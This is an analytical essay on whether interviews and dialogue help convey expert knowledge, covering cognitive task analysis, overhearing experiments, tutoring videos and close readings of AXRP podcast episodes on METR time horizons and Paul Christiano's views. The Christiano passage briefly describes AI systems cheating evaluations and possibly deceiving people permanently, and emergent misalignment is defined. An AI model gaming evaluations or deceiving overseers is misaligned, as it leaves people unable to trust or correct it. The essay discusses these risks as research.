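The list came from the interviews, so the teaching looks less complete than it would against an independent standard. Some omissions were probably harmless, because a student watching the operation can see part of what the surgeon doesn't say. The averages come from three filmed surgeons and could easily have been different.

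An earlier study by Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) supports the same conclusion with even weaker evidence. Nine trauma surgeons described from memory how to insert a temporary shunt into a damaged artery in the leg, five of them with surgical instruments and visual aids available. They left out nearly 70% of the decisions. A tenth surgeon went through cognitive task analysis and gave a much fuller account than any of these groups. The comparison relies on this one interview, and the surgeon might have been unusually articulate.

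### Training built on the interviews

More complete answers are useful only if learners do better with them. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) combined studies comparing training based on cognitive task analysis with other training. The comparison groups were also taught, from material whose designers had chosen the content by other methods, so the result does not simply show that training is better than no training.

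They expressed each result as Hedges's g, which puts studies with different tests on one scale:

g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ is the average score of the group whose training came from cognitive task analysis, and M₂ is the average score of the comparison group. The standard deviation within the groups, s, measures how much individual scores vary, and N is the total number of learners. The first bracket is slightly less than one, which corrects for the fact that differences tend to be overestimated in small studies.

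The overall effect size was 0.871, which is large for research on training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the first group would have done better than about 81% of the comparison group. But the effect varied substantially with the version of cognitive task analysis and the setting, and the analysis combined relatively few studies.

Alma Schaafstal, Jan Maarten Schraagen and Marcel van Berlo (2000) used cognitive task analysis to redesign a Dutch navy course for technicians who find faults in weapon systems. Technicians who took the new course solved about twice as many problems as those who took the regular one, and in less time. But the new course taught a systematic way of troubleshooting that the regular one lacked. Interviews and observations helped the designers see that technicians needed this method, and the designers then had to work out how to teach it.

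The average has the same problem. People who do a cognitive task analysis probably also take more care over the lessons, so if their courses do better than ordinary ones, some of the difference may come from that care rather than from the interviews. In a cleaner test, the same designers would build one course from an expert's unaided account and another from an interview, with everything else held constant.

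### Language models as interviewers

Trained interviewers are expensive, and a language model could conduct the same kind of interview at very little cost. To know whether it works, researchers have to measure how much information the model gets from people, as Sullivan and colleagues measured what surgeons reported, and not just whether people enjoyed talking to it.

Gianlucca Zuin and colleagues measured this, though with simulated employees, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025). Their model had to reconstruct a dataset's description from knowledge scattered across a company. It questioned one employee after another, criticised its draft and decided what to ask next. Over 864 simulations, it recovered 94.9% of the full description, often without reaching the specialist who knew the most.

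This tests whether a model can keep track of missing information and pursue it, as a research interviewer must. Despite the title, we learn little from it about the kind of tacit knowledge surgeons have. A simulated employee's knowledge is presumably already in words and can be drawn out with the right question, whereas the surgeons knew how to operate but couldn't put a third of the steps into words.

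A model interviewer also starts with most of a field's vocabulary, which would help it follow a researcher's detailed explanations. But like an expert interviewer, it might not ask the researcher to explain terms that a newcomer doesn't know.

### From answers to an explanation

Most of this evidence concerns procedures. A cricothyrotomy has an accepted sequence of steps, so an investigator can count how many the surgeon mentioned. There is no such list for an explanation of a research result. Its most valuable parts may be a reason to doubt the obvious interpretation or an account of why an earlier approach failed. These are more like the decisions that surgeons left out than the actions they described, so questions might recover proportionally more in research than in surgery. However, researchers argue about their reasons as part of their work, so they may leave fewer of them unsaid.

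The interviewers had training and a fixed set of prompts, and they could return to the same step until the answer was complete. A podcast host has to keep the audience interested, so they may move on from a vague answer that a trained interviewer would have pursued.

The work done after the interview may matter even more. *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), the National Research Council's review of research on improving human performance, discusses getting knowledge out of experts and passing it on to novices in separate sections of its chapter on expertise. In cognitive task analysis, different people often do the two jobs. Analysts remove repetition from the interview notes, put the steps in order and reconcile the experts' accounts. Someone then turns the result into lessons with examples and practice. The learners in Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's studies learned from that material rather than from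 a recording of the interview.

Hosts who publish a conversation usually skip this work. They may cut a few minutes or add a transcript with headings, but they rarely reorganise the answers. The benefit that Tofel-Grehl and Feldon measured may therefore not carry over to podcasts. It applies more directly to Wentworth's adjunct distiller, who interviews a researcher and then writes the explanation.

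## Experiments on learning from other people's dialogue

Psychologists and education researchers have had people hear or watch a conversation they couldn't join, much as podcast listeners do, and then tested what they had understood. These overhearers have often done worse than the person who took part, but in most comparisons they have done at least as well as people who listened to one person explaining alone.

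### Overhearing a description

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark (1989) reused the card-matching task with abstract figures called tangrams. Chen (2022) recounts in *Learning by Watching Tutorial Videos* that 20 students did the task in pairs while 40 others overheard them and tried to arrange the same figures. The overhearers heard every word but placed the figures less accurately than the partners did, as the theory of grounding predicts. Those who listened from the start did better than those who joined in the third round.

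Jean Fox Tree (1999) used tangrams too, but all 167 of her students were overhearers. Some heard two people working out which figure was which, and others heard one person describing the figures without a partner's replies. Those who heard the dialogue identified the figures more accurately.

The two results are compatible because Schober and Clark compared overhearing a dialogue with taking part in it, while Fox Tree compared it with overhearing a monologue. Catchpole (2006), in *Interaction in dialogue*, combines the two findings into a ranking, with taking part best, overhearing a conversation second, and hearing someone who gets no feedback worst. A podcast listener can't take part, so Fox Tree's comparison is more useful for choosing between an interview and a recorded talk.

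Fox Tree proposed two reasons for the advantage. Two people may see a figure differently, one as a chicken and the other as an ice skater, which gives the overhearer two chances to recognise it. Conversation also contains more discourse markers, words such as "oh" and "well" that show how a remark relates to the one before. Catchpole replicated and extended the experiment to test both ideas, and concluded that feedback generally improves communication for everyone, including overhearers.

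Fox Tree, Tolins and Zeamer (2018), in *Overhearing Dialogues and Monologues*, found that the wording partners agreed on was not inherently easier to understand, so the advantage couldn't come from partners settling on better wording than one person would choose alone. If the same is true of research interviews, an editor who keeps only the phrases that host and guest ended up with would lose whatever had helped the overhearers.

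In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) studied what happens when an overhearer later joins the conversation. In each of 32 groups of three students, a director described the figures to a partner for six rounds and then switched to a new partner. The groups differed in where the new partner had spent the first six rounds.

| Where the new partner had been | Seconds needed for their first round | Director's words per figure |
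|---|---|---|
| At the director's table, silent, with a view of the figures | 70 | 15 |
| In another room, watching the figures and listening on a monitor | 128 | 23 |
| In the same room, listening without a view of the figures | 217 | 46 |
| In another room, doing an unrelated task | 196 | 30 |

The students who had only listened were no faster than those who had heard nothing, and the directors used more words with them. They knew the phrases but had never seen what the phrases referred to. Listeners to an audio podcast may be in the same position when the guest talks through a diagram from the paper.

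Pairs that included a student who had watched on the monitor took almost twice as long as pairs that included one who had sat at the table, although both students had seen and heard the same things. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's explanation is that the director could treat a silent person at the table as part of the conversation, but couldn't be sure what someone in another room had followed. Some of the extra time was therefore due to the director being cautious rather than the viewer being confused.

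*Remembering conversation in group settings* tested 60 participants' recall of conversations after a brief delay and found that overhearers also remembered less of the content than the speakers or the people they had addressed, and were worse at remembering who had said what. In a research interview, a listener who mixes up the speakers might remember the host's mistaken paraphrase as the researcher's own view.

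### Recorded tutoring

Recognising a figure is very different from understanding a scientific idea. Education researchers have studied something closer to that understanding by recording a tutor teaching one student, the tutee, and showing the recording to other students.

Michelene Chi, Marguerite Roy and Robert Hausmann (2008) taught 70 undergraduates to solve physics problems about motion. Some worked with an expert tutor. Others watched a recording of a tutoring session, alone or with a partner, while solving the same problems as the student in the recording. The rest studied without a video, alone or with a partner. *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone* (Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues, 2011) reports that pairs who watched the recording learned as much as the tutored students, while students who watched alone did not.

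Kasia Muldner, Rachel Lam and Chi (2014) then compared tutoring videos with lectures. Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017), in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, describe that experiment in detail and try to explain its result.

The topic was diffusion, the process that spreads a drop of dye through water. The dye seems to flow in one direction, but each molecule moves at random, which students find hard to accept. One tutee said the molecules were "trying to reach equilibrium", as though they had intentions.

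Five tutors, only one with much tutoring experience, each taught two undergraduates on camera and also recorded lectures on the same material. Nobody followed a script. The tutoring videos averaged 25 minutes and the lectures 21. Forty other undergraduates watched in pairs, half watching the tutoring and half the lectures. Each pair worked through the tutees' problems in a shared workbook, and could pause, rewind and take as long as they liked.

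All the students took a multiple-choice test before and after. Chi and colleagues concentrated on the 11 of 29 questions that applied the idea to unfamiliar situations. They measured improvement as d, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. The tutees improved by 1.07 and the students who watched tutoring by 1.08. Those who watched lectures improved by 0.36, which was small enough to be due to chance.

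The students who watched tutoring also gained significantly more than those who watched lectures. Chi and colleagues print the size of this difference as d = 0.07, which must be a mistake, because their test statistic was t = 2.05. With 20 students in each group,

d = t × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 2.05 × 0.316 ≈ 0.65.

The difference is substantial, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated the 40 students as independent, although they had learned in pairs and partners probably influenced each other's scores. Even with that assumption, the result was only just significant. It also covers fewer than half of the questions, the ones Chi and colleagues singled out because their theory predicts a benefit for deeper learning.

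### Watching alone or with a partner

Everyone who watched a video in that experiment watched it with a partner, whereas most people listen to podcasts alone. To separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of having a partner, an experiment has to vary both.

Muldner and colleagues had done this in 2011 with 65 eighth-grade students, again teaching diffusion. One tutor made both videos, and the tutee was an eighth-grader who had scored 61% on the initial test. Each student's gain was the share of the possible improvement that he or she achieved:

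gain = (final % − initial %) / (100 − initial %).

Students in pairs gained an average of 21.0%, compared with 5.5% for those who watched alone. Overall, watching tutoring rather than a lecture made no significant difference. Dialogue did help with questions that the videos had answered explicitly, where the average gain was 39.3% after tutoring and 23.6% after a lecture. Students hardly improved on questions that required further inference, so a difference between the formats couldn't have shown up there.

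Chen studied 60 junior high school students in China who were learning a topic in psychology. They learned more from dialogue than from monologue only if they watched in pairs, and having a partner helped only those who watched dialogue. Chen also describes an experiment by Scotty Craig and colleagues (2009) in which 67 college students watched lectures on rotational motion. Those in pairs discussed the problems but learned no more than those who watched alone.

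If this pattern holds for research podcasts, people who discuss an episode in a reading group would benefit from the conversation, while those who listen alone might learn as much from a good talk. But the experiments were small, and a much larger study in online courses found a benefit for people watching alone.

### The learner on screen

Chi and colleagues looked for the source of the benefit by coding everything the tutors, tutees and viewers said in the diffusion experiment.

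The benefit did not seem to come from covering more material. The researchers listed 20 relevant concepts. The tutors mentioned an average of 14.5 of them in the lectures and 10.9 in the tutoring sessions. The tutees brought up another 3.6 in the sessions, so the totals were equal. The usual argument for research interviews, that they draw extra content out of the expert, therefore doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

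The difference was in how the viewers behaved. Chi's theory of learning sorts students' behaviour into four kinds. Passive students only pay attention, and active students do something with the material without adding to it, such as copying an answer. Constructive students produce something new, such as their own explanation, and interactive students do so together. The theory predicts that learning increases in that order.

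In the diffusion experiment, students who watched tutoring made an average of 45 relevant comments each to their partners, compared with 28 for those who watched lectures. They worked out 16.7 of the 22 workbook answers themselves, while the lecture viewers worked out 10.9 and copied the rest. Across both groups, pairs who made more relevant comments also learned more, with a correlation of 0.50.

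Viewers paid particular attention to the tutee. Pairs watching tutoring videos referred to the tutee's statements 8.7 times per video and to the tutor's 4.0 times. Chi and colleagues suggest that beginners find another beginner's way of thinking easier to follow. They also think viewers imitate good learning habits, because viewers asked each other more questions on problems where the tutee had asked more.

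The tutee's mistakes may also help. Tutees said something wrong in 27 of the 70 problem discussions, and the tutor corrected them every time. Viewers made an average of 8.4 relevant comments in those discussions and 5.3 in the others. But tutees probably made more mistakes on harder problems, which would have given the viewers more to talk about anyway. Viewers commented slightly more right after a mistake than right before it (3.7 times compared with 2.9), which is better evidence that the mistake itself had an effect.

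Derek Muller, a physics education researcher who later became known for the YouTube channel Veritasium, studied mistakes more directly. He and his colleagues (2008) made several videos about Newton's laws. One was a concise lecture, another was a lecture that also stated common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong, and a third presented the same misconceptions in a dialogue between a student and a tutor. Students tended to describe the concise lecture as clear and the dialogue as confusing, but they learned more from the dialogue.

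Muller's explanation is that a clear lecture lets students believe they already knew the material, so they don't notice where it contradicts their own ideas. If he is right, listeners' opinions of an interview's clarity are a poor guide to how much they learned.

But the students also learned well from the lone lecturer who refuted the misconceptions. That may be why Muldner and colleagues count this experiment as finding no difference between dialogue and monologue, while Chi and colleagues count it as favoring dialogue. Addressing the misconceptions seems to have mattered more than the number of speakers. A researcher writing alone could also address readers' misconceptions, especially after hearing them from a questioner.

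Muller's group think that viewers learn from the corrections themselves. Chi and colleagues disagree, because the number of mistakes or corrections in a video did not significantly predict how much its viewers learned. They think that seeing someone struggle makes viewers try harder. Their data can't settle the question, because only ten pairs watched tutoring, and in a sample that small a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. The correlations were 0.31 for mistakes and 0.33 for corrections, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

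### Dialogue videos in real courses

Students in a laboratory have little to do except watch the video, while students taking a course can skip ahead, do other work or leave it until the night before the exam.

*Failure to replicate using dialogue videos in learning* (2018) compares dialogue videos with monologue videos in a real biology course that combined online and classroom teaching. Students who had the dialogue videos did not learn significantly more. The paper offers three possible reasons: how the videos integrated the content, the choice of tutees, and the students' preference for monologue.

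These explanations came after the result, so they are hypotheses for further experiments and do not support the original finding. The students' preference is the most worrying of them for podcasts. Muller's students learned from a format they found confusing, but they were in an experiment, whereas a person who finds an interview harder to follow than a talk can stop listening.

Qian, Hong and Chi (2024) tried again on a larger scale in *Learning from watching dialog and monolog videos in online STEM courses*. The instructor of an online biology course recorded six lessons twice, once as lectures and once while tutoring a former student. A calculus instructor did the same. Qian and colleagues asked for tutees who had done moderately well in earlier courses and were comfortable thinking aloud, and gave the instructors about 45 minutes of guidance on tutoring. The final test counted towards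 students' grades.

| Course and way of watching | Students | Average final score, monologue | Average final score, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, alone | 228 | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Biology, in pairs | 188 | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| Calculus, alone | 74 | 46.2% | 57.8% |

Dialogue did significantly better in all three comparisons. In biology, its advantage was 3.4 percentage points, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, whether students watched alone or in pairs. This is the best evidence that people watching alone can benefit, and it counts against the pattern Chen found. The calculus result is larger but less certain, because it comes from 74 students and a 13-question test.

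Having a partner made less difference in biology than in the laboratory. Pairs scored about one point higher than students who watched alone, but the two arrangements ran in different semesters, so the difference might have had another cause. Qian and colleagues also report that pairs answered 11.5 of the questions that required inference correctly, compared with 7.8 for solo students, but the solo students' scores on the two kinds of question don't add up to their overall score, so that gap is doubtful.

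The dialogue videos were also longer than the lectures, averaging 36 minutes against 26 in biology and 22 against 15 in calculus. Over six lessons, the dialogue group in biology spent an extra hour watching and got about one more question right out of 31. The dialogue group in calculus spent an extra 42 minutes and got about one and a half more right out of 13. The lecture groups had no extra study time to match, and an hour of revision might have helped them as much.

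Time probably isn't the whole explanation, because Muldner and colleagues found some advantage for dialogue in 2011 with videos that differed in length by less than two minutes. But the extra time matters a lot for research debt, because a conversation that takes 40% longer to teach slightly more may not save its audience any effort.

Dialogue also helped with different kinds of question in different studies. It helped the eighth-graders only with points that the video had stated outright, and the calculus students only with questions that required inference. The biology students did better on both. These differences could be real and depend on how difficult the material is for the audience. They could also be partly chance, since dividing a test into parts gives researchers more opportunities to find a difference.

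### Tutees and podcast hosts

In a tutoring session, the expert asks most of the questions. The tutors in the diffusion videos asked an average of 17.8 questions that required inference, while the tutees asked 3.0 questions of any kind. Viewers therefore watched a beginner being prompted to reason aloud. In a research interview, the host asks the questions, so listeners mostly hear the expert's reasoning and learn about the host's only when he offers a guess or a paraphrase.

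The tutees also made an average of 3.6 incorrect statements per video, of the sort that viewers might have made. An expert host makes fewer mistakes, and those are likely to be about finer points, so they help listeners who know nearly as much as he does. He could voice a beginner's misunderstanding on purpose, as Muller's scripted student did, but only if he foresaw it.

The work that viewers did themselves may be an even bigger difference. Qian and colleagues gave every student a worksheet, had the instructor tell them when to pause and complete it, and received worksheets from over 94% of them. They conclude that dialogue helps provided that students engage with the material this way. Someone who listens to a podcast while cooking or driving does no such exercises. If Chi is right that dialogue works by making viewers more active, that listener might get little or none of the benefit.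 A listener who pauses to predict the guest's answer should get more.

The videos lasted between 15 and 36 minutes on average, and viewers could see slides, drawings or simulations. A research interview can run for three hours with no pictures. The experiments don't show how long people pay attention in that format, or how well they follow an argument that depends on something the guest said an hour earlier.

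Their lessons also covered settled science. The tutors knew the correct account of diffusion, and a multiple-choice test could check whether viewers had learned it. Someone who listens to an interview about a new safety technique may mainly need to know how far to trust the result and why other researchers doubt it. Testing this would require different questions, and experts might disagree about the answers.

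These experiments compared dialogue with lectures, but the alternatives to a research interview are the paper and written summaries. In the diffusion experiments, every student read the same two-page text before watching anything, so the results can't show whether a few more pages of good writing would have taught the students as much as the 25 minutes of tutoring they watched.

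## How an AXRP interview draws out an explanation

Daniel Filan started AXRP as a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The guests on the first three episodes were all CHAI researchers, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). According to METR's undated staff page, *Daniel Filan*, he finished his doctorate in 2024 and has managed research at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and assessed risks at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. He is therefore more of a colleague to his guests than a journalist would be.

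### The programme

In early September 2026, the feed for Filan's *AXRP* held 63 episodes, the newest a conversation of 2 hours 40 minutes with the forecaster Eli Lifland. The *AXRP* page on the podcast directory Play Podcasts gives a median length of 1 hour 47 minutes and a total of roughly 100 hours. Reading a transcript is quicker than listening, but the transcripts are still long. A 2025 episode with Jason Gross lasts 2 hours 36 minutes, and LessWrong's *AXRP* page estimates that its transcript takes 89 minutes to read.

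Each episode comes with a transcript, links to the research, and a list of topics with timestamps. Filan has had help with audio editing since 2021 and with transcription since 2022. The episode notes can also include corrections. In the notes for a February 2026 episode about programs that simulate each other, the guest, Caspar Oesterheld, says that an answer he gave two hours in was wrong. Someone who only listens to the recording may miss the correction.

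In *Announcing The Filan Cabinet*, a post about his second podcast, Filan wrote that on AXRP he tries to draw out researchers' underlying views, including why they think their work matters and which lines of research they find promising. He wants listeners to understand those views but doesn't say how much they should already know. His preparation shows in the interviews. Filan corrected one guest who half-remembered an example from his own paper, and later asked him about a diagram in the appendices.

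That guest was David Rein, who works at METR. A close reading of passages chosen from his interview can show that a question sometimes draws out something the paper lacks, but not how often this happens across 63 episodes or whether listeners understand more because of it.

### What a time horizon is

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for a result in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which Rein co-wrote. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

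The researchers assembled 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Among the longest is an eight-hour job to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR usually took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each one. The geometric mean of 10 and 40 minutes is 20 minutes, while the ordinary average is 25, so one very slow person affects it less. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

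p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is σ(0), which is one half.

Succeeding half the time is not very reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was five times shorter, it would have completed 22-minute tasks 80% of the time. It would also have completed nine-hour tasks 20% of the time, because the success curve is symmetrical in the log of task length.

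Time horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. People often misread a time horizon as how long an AI can work on its own. About three weeks after the AXRP episode came out, METR (2026) published a correction of this and other misreadings, written by one of the paper's main authors.

### Six questions

Filan's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) begins with a general question about the paper. Rein talks for almost six minutes about the motivation, the measure and the trend, and most of what he says is also in the paper's introduction. The narrower questions that follow draw out more from him.

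| Kind of question | What Filan asked | Where the answer was |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a definition (0:10:54) | What counts as the time a task takes people? | In the paper, with a drawback that Rein left out |
| Proposing a counterexample (0:14:31) | Can two tasks take equally long when one is much harder? | New |
| Asking why (0:33:20) | Was time just the first measure of difficulty you tried? | Partly in the appendices |
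| Asking about confidence (0:46:32) | Is growth faster than exponential? | Both trends in the paper, Rein's guess between them new |
| Asking about risk (1:04:10) | How would you tell from time horizons that AI is speeding up AI research? | Threshold in an appendix, doubts about it new |
| Restating to check (1:26:28) | Is the failure rate per unit of human time? | New, from work that came after the paper |

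METR has since revised and retitled the paper. The revision also lacks the new answers, but some of its passages that match Rein's other answers may not have been in the version Filan read.

### From a definition to a reason

Filan asked how METR defines the time a task takes, given that people differ. Rein said that METR looks for people who would plausibly do such work, because timing someone off the street wouldn't be useful, and that it counts only successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues explain all of this and add that dropping the failures tends to make tasks look shorter than they are, so the models that complete them look weaker than they are. This effect is worst for the longest tasks, where people often fail more than half the time.

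Filan's next question started from the same rule. If the measure counts only people who can do a task, multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation might both take a couple of minutes. The equation seems harder because far fewer people know how to solve it, but the measure would rate the two as equal.

Rein replied that METR wanted to leave expertise out. Other benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) already measure it, and they show models solving Olympiad mathematics that very few people can do. The same models often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He thought that time, with expertise removed, might come closer to measuring agency, and suggested the number of actions a task requires as a rough intuition for it. He warned that this was speculative.

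Kwa and colleagues present time horizon as an intuitive measure that can compare models of very different ability, but they don't make this argument, so a reader who thought of the differential equation would have had to guess at the reply. As in the invented exchange about the probe, the questioner objected to the researcher's first answer, and the researcher responded with a reason.

More than an hour later, Filan asked whether the price of hiring someone might predict AI success better, since it reflects both expertise and time. Rein gave the counterexample of people who did long multiplications for a living in the 1940s. Anyone judging by their pay would have expected machines to take a very long time to match them, but calculators soon did.

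Later work supports Filan's suspicion that time is an imperfect stand-in for difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

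This problem differs from Filan's, in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. One possible cause was already in an appendix. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

### Answers from the appendices

Filan listed other ways to measure difficulty, such as asking people to rate tasks or counting how many fail, and asked whether METR had compared them with time. Rein said METR had checked some but certainly not all. He thought success rates would depend heavily on who attempted the task. Filan replied that the same seemed true of time.

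Rein was less sure, arguing that a success is more informative than a failure because people also fail when they get bored, have never used a particular tool, or quit early for a task that is more likely to earn them a bonus. Kwa and colleagues make much the same argument in an appendix.

They also report strong evidence for Filan's side that neither he nor Rein mentioned. When METR timed people on a few real problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The choice of whom to time can therefore change a task's length by more than a factor of ten. Without this evidence, a listener would have underestimated Filan's objection.

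Speaking from memory also makes numbers less exact. Filan asked when models began to manage tasks that take an expert 3 to 15 minutes. Rein first said around 2022, then worked backwards from the current trend to 15 minutes in mid-2023, and they settled on GPT-4. A reader could find a figure faster in the paper by Kwa and colleagues, which gives a horizon of 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

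### How sure, and how worried

The questions about confidence and risk drew out judgements that a paper has less room for. Filan asked whether time horizons were growing superexponentially, meaning that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Rein said he would love to know. Ben West made the first version of the graph in December 2024, using only that year's models, and it showed a doubling time of four months. METR then added older models, which gave the slower trend of seven months. Since the paper came out, the faster trend had predicted new models better, so Rein guessed, with very low confidence, that growth was still exponential but at the faster rate.

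Kwa and colleagues report both trends and tell some of this history in an appendix. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven leading models. Rein's guess between the two was new, and would interest people trying to predict the next year of progress.

Filan also made sure listeners knew how old the numbers were. When Rein said models could "currently" do two-hour tasks half the time, Filan explained that this meant late September 2025 and that editing might take a while. When the episode came out in January, its description listed a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

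METR's main worry is that AI systems will take over much of AI research and make progress very fast. Filan asked how he could use time horizons to tell when that was about to happen. Rein said he would be a lot more concerned at about 40 hours, or one week of work. Kwa and colleagues give a similar threshold, tens of hours, in an appendix.

Rein added that he trusted this threshold less than he might have before, because METR had since run a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by about 20%, and the programmers had badly misjudged the effect. Filan then suggested that METR's tasks might not cover every ability AI needs to improve itself. If it needs five, having four is very different from having all five. Rein called the concern legitimate and said the way to check would be to set aside a group of tasks that differed systematically from the rest, which METR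 had not done.

Some new material emerged without a pointed question. When Filan asked whether METR wanted to forecast the future or measure the present, Rein volunteered that he had been extremely sceptical of plotting progress against calendar time. He had expected progress to depend on arbitrary decisions by companies, and the steady trend made him more interested in economics. An informal setting might bring out this sort of remark regardless of who was asking.

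### A restatement that added an idea

Late in the interview, Rein suggested that an AI system might have a constant failure rate. Filan asked whether he meant per unit of time that a human takes. A listener could otherwise have assumed that he meant the AI's own working time.

Rein confirmed it and credited the idea to Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which came out two months after METR's paper. If every extra minute of human work carries the same chance of a fatal mistake, then

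p = 2^(−t/h).

This curve has one number to fit for each model, while METR's has two. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h, so the 50% horizon should be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long.

Filan recalled that Lawrence Chan, another of the paper's authors, had said METR's curve fits better. Rein agreed but wasn't sure how much a better fit should count when the other model is simpler. Listeners thus heard a criticism of the paper, a reply to it, and one author's view of both.

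### Steps a newcomer would miss

The clearest gap is in the same discussion. Rein had said in his opening answer that METR estimates the 50% point "in a particular way that we could get into", but they never did. When he later compared a logistic fit with an exponential one, nobody had explained what the curves were for. They also didn't mention that 80% horizons are several times shorter than 50% ones, so a listener could easily have thought models were more dependable on long tasks than they were.

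Some of the examples also needed explaining. Filan asked for a hard task, and Rein described a neural network whose embeddings someone had scrambled. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words or pieces of words. Filan, who has a doctorate in computer science, didn't ask what embeddings were. No one explained hash collisions either, which occur when a scrambling function turns two different inputs into the same output.

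Filan did help listeners elsewhere by comparing 8 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to about six Bibles and by explaining that Jensen Huang runs Nvidia. He was quicker to clarify names and unfamiliar quantities than steps he already knew, as theories of conversation predict for an expert interviewer.

Filan also spent about six minutes on a book about the history of thermometers. Early scientists wanted a fixed point for their scales and found that water boils at varying temperatures, while the steam above it stays at a steady temperature, partly because dust gives the vapour something to condense on. Filan wondered whether time horizons follow a smooth trend for a similar reason, because many messy details add up to something regular. Rein loved the idea, and it led him to the constant failure rate. But Filan was doing the explaining during this digression, and listeners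 had to wait longer to hear how METR calculates a time horizon.

### A worldview instead of a paper

In 2021, Filan interviewed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, about his overall view of how AI could go wrong. Christiano said early on that a failure to align AI might make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Filan asked whether he meant the loss if alignment failed, or an average that accounted for the chance that it wouldn't.

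In the simplest case, the average is

expected loss = chance of failure × loss if it happens.

When asked, Christiano said he meant the average, and he put the loss from complete failure at close to 100%. If every failure were complete, his figure would imply a 10% to 20% chance of losing nearly everything. On the other reading, even certain failure would mean losing no more than a fifth of humanity's potential.

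Filan also asked "what's alignment?" on the listener's behalf, although he obviously knew, and Christiano defined it.

Later, Filan asked why people wouldn't simply fix AI systems as problems came up. Christiano said his answer had two parts, and spoke at length about the first. Each time a system cheated to get a good evaluation, people could judge it over a longer period, and this would work until the systems found a way to deceive everyone permanently. Filan summarised this and asked, "Was there a part two?" Christiano then said there might be no easy fix, and he wasn't aware of any long-term strategy for building aligned AI systems of arbitrary ability. He might never have got to this part without the reminder. In the Rein interview, nobody went back to the explanation Rein had offered to give.

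It is harder to tell which parts of Christiano's answers were new, because there is no single paper to compare them with. For his views on economic growth, he referred listeners to blog posts by Holden Karnofsky and reports by the funder Open Philanthropy, which they would have had to read to check that part of the argument.

Filan explained "bullish" and "Foom", a nickname for the idea that an AI system could go from unremarkable to running the world within weeks. But Christiano mentioned MIRI without saying what it was. He also said that his prediction of a rapid economic transition would change if humans and AI systems were "complementary", and Filan didn't ask about the word. In economics, it means that each makes the other more productive, so work that only people can do might hold back growth however cheap AI becomes. A listener who took it to mean only that people and AI work well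 together would have missed an important exception to the prediction.

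## The same research in a paper, a distillation and two interviews

Comparing Rein's interview with his paper shows what one conversation added, but the result may depend on the topic and the host as much as on the form. A fairer comparison looks at the same research in several forms. Singular learning theory, which relates the shape of a neural network's loss function to what the network learns, suits this because its proponents have explained it in papers, a written series and podcasts. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. It involves much less mathematics, so it shows how a generalist interviewer handles an easier subject.

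### What the learning coefficient measures

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Many different parameter settings can give the same predictions, which breaks assumptions that classical statistics relies on. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with models like this.

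The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly the region of nearly perfect settings shrinks as we require a lower loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its best setting is w = 0. We accept any setting whose loss is below a small tolerance, ε. If the loss is w², the acceptable settings lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). If it is w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4).

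| Tolerance ε | Width of the acceptable range for w² | Width of the acceptable range for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

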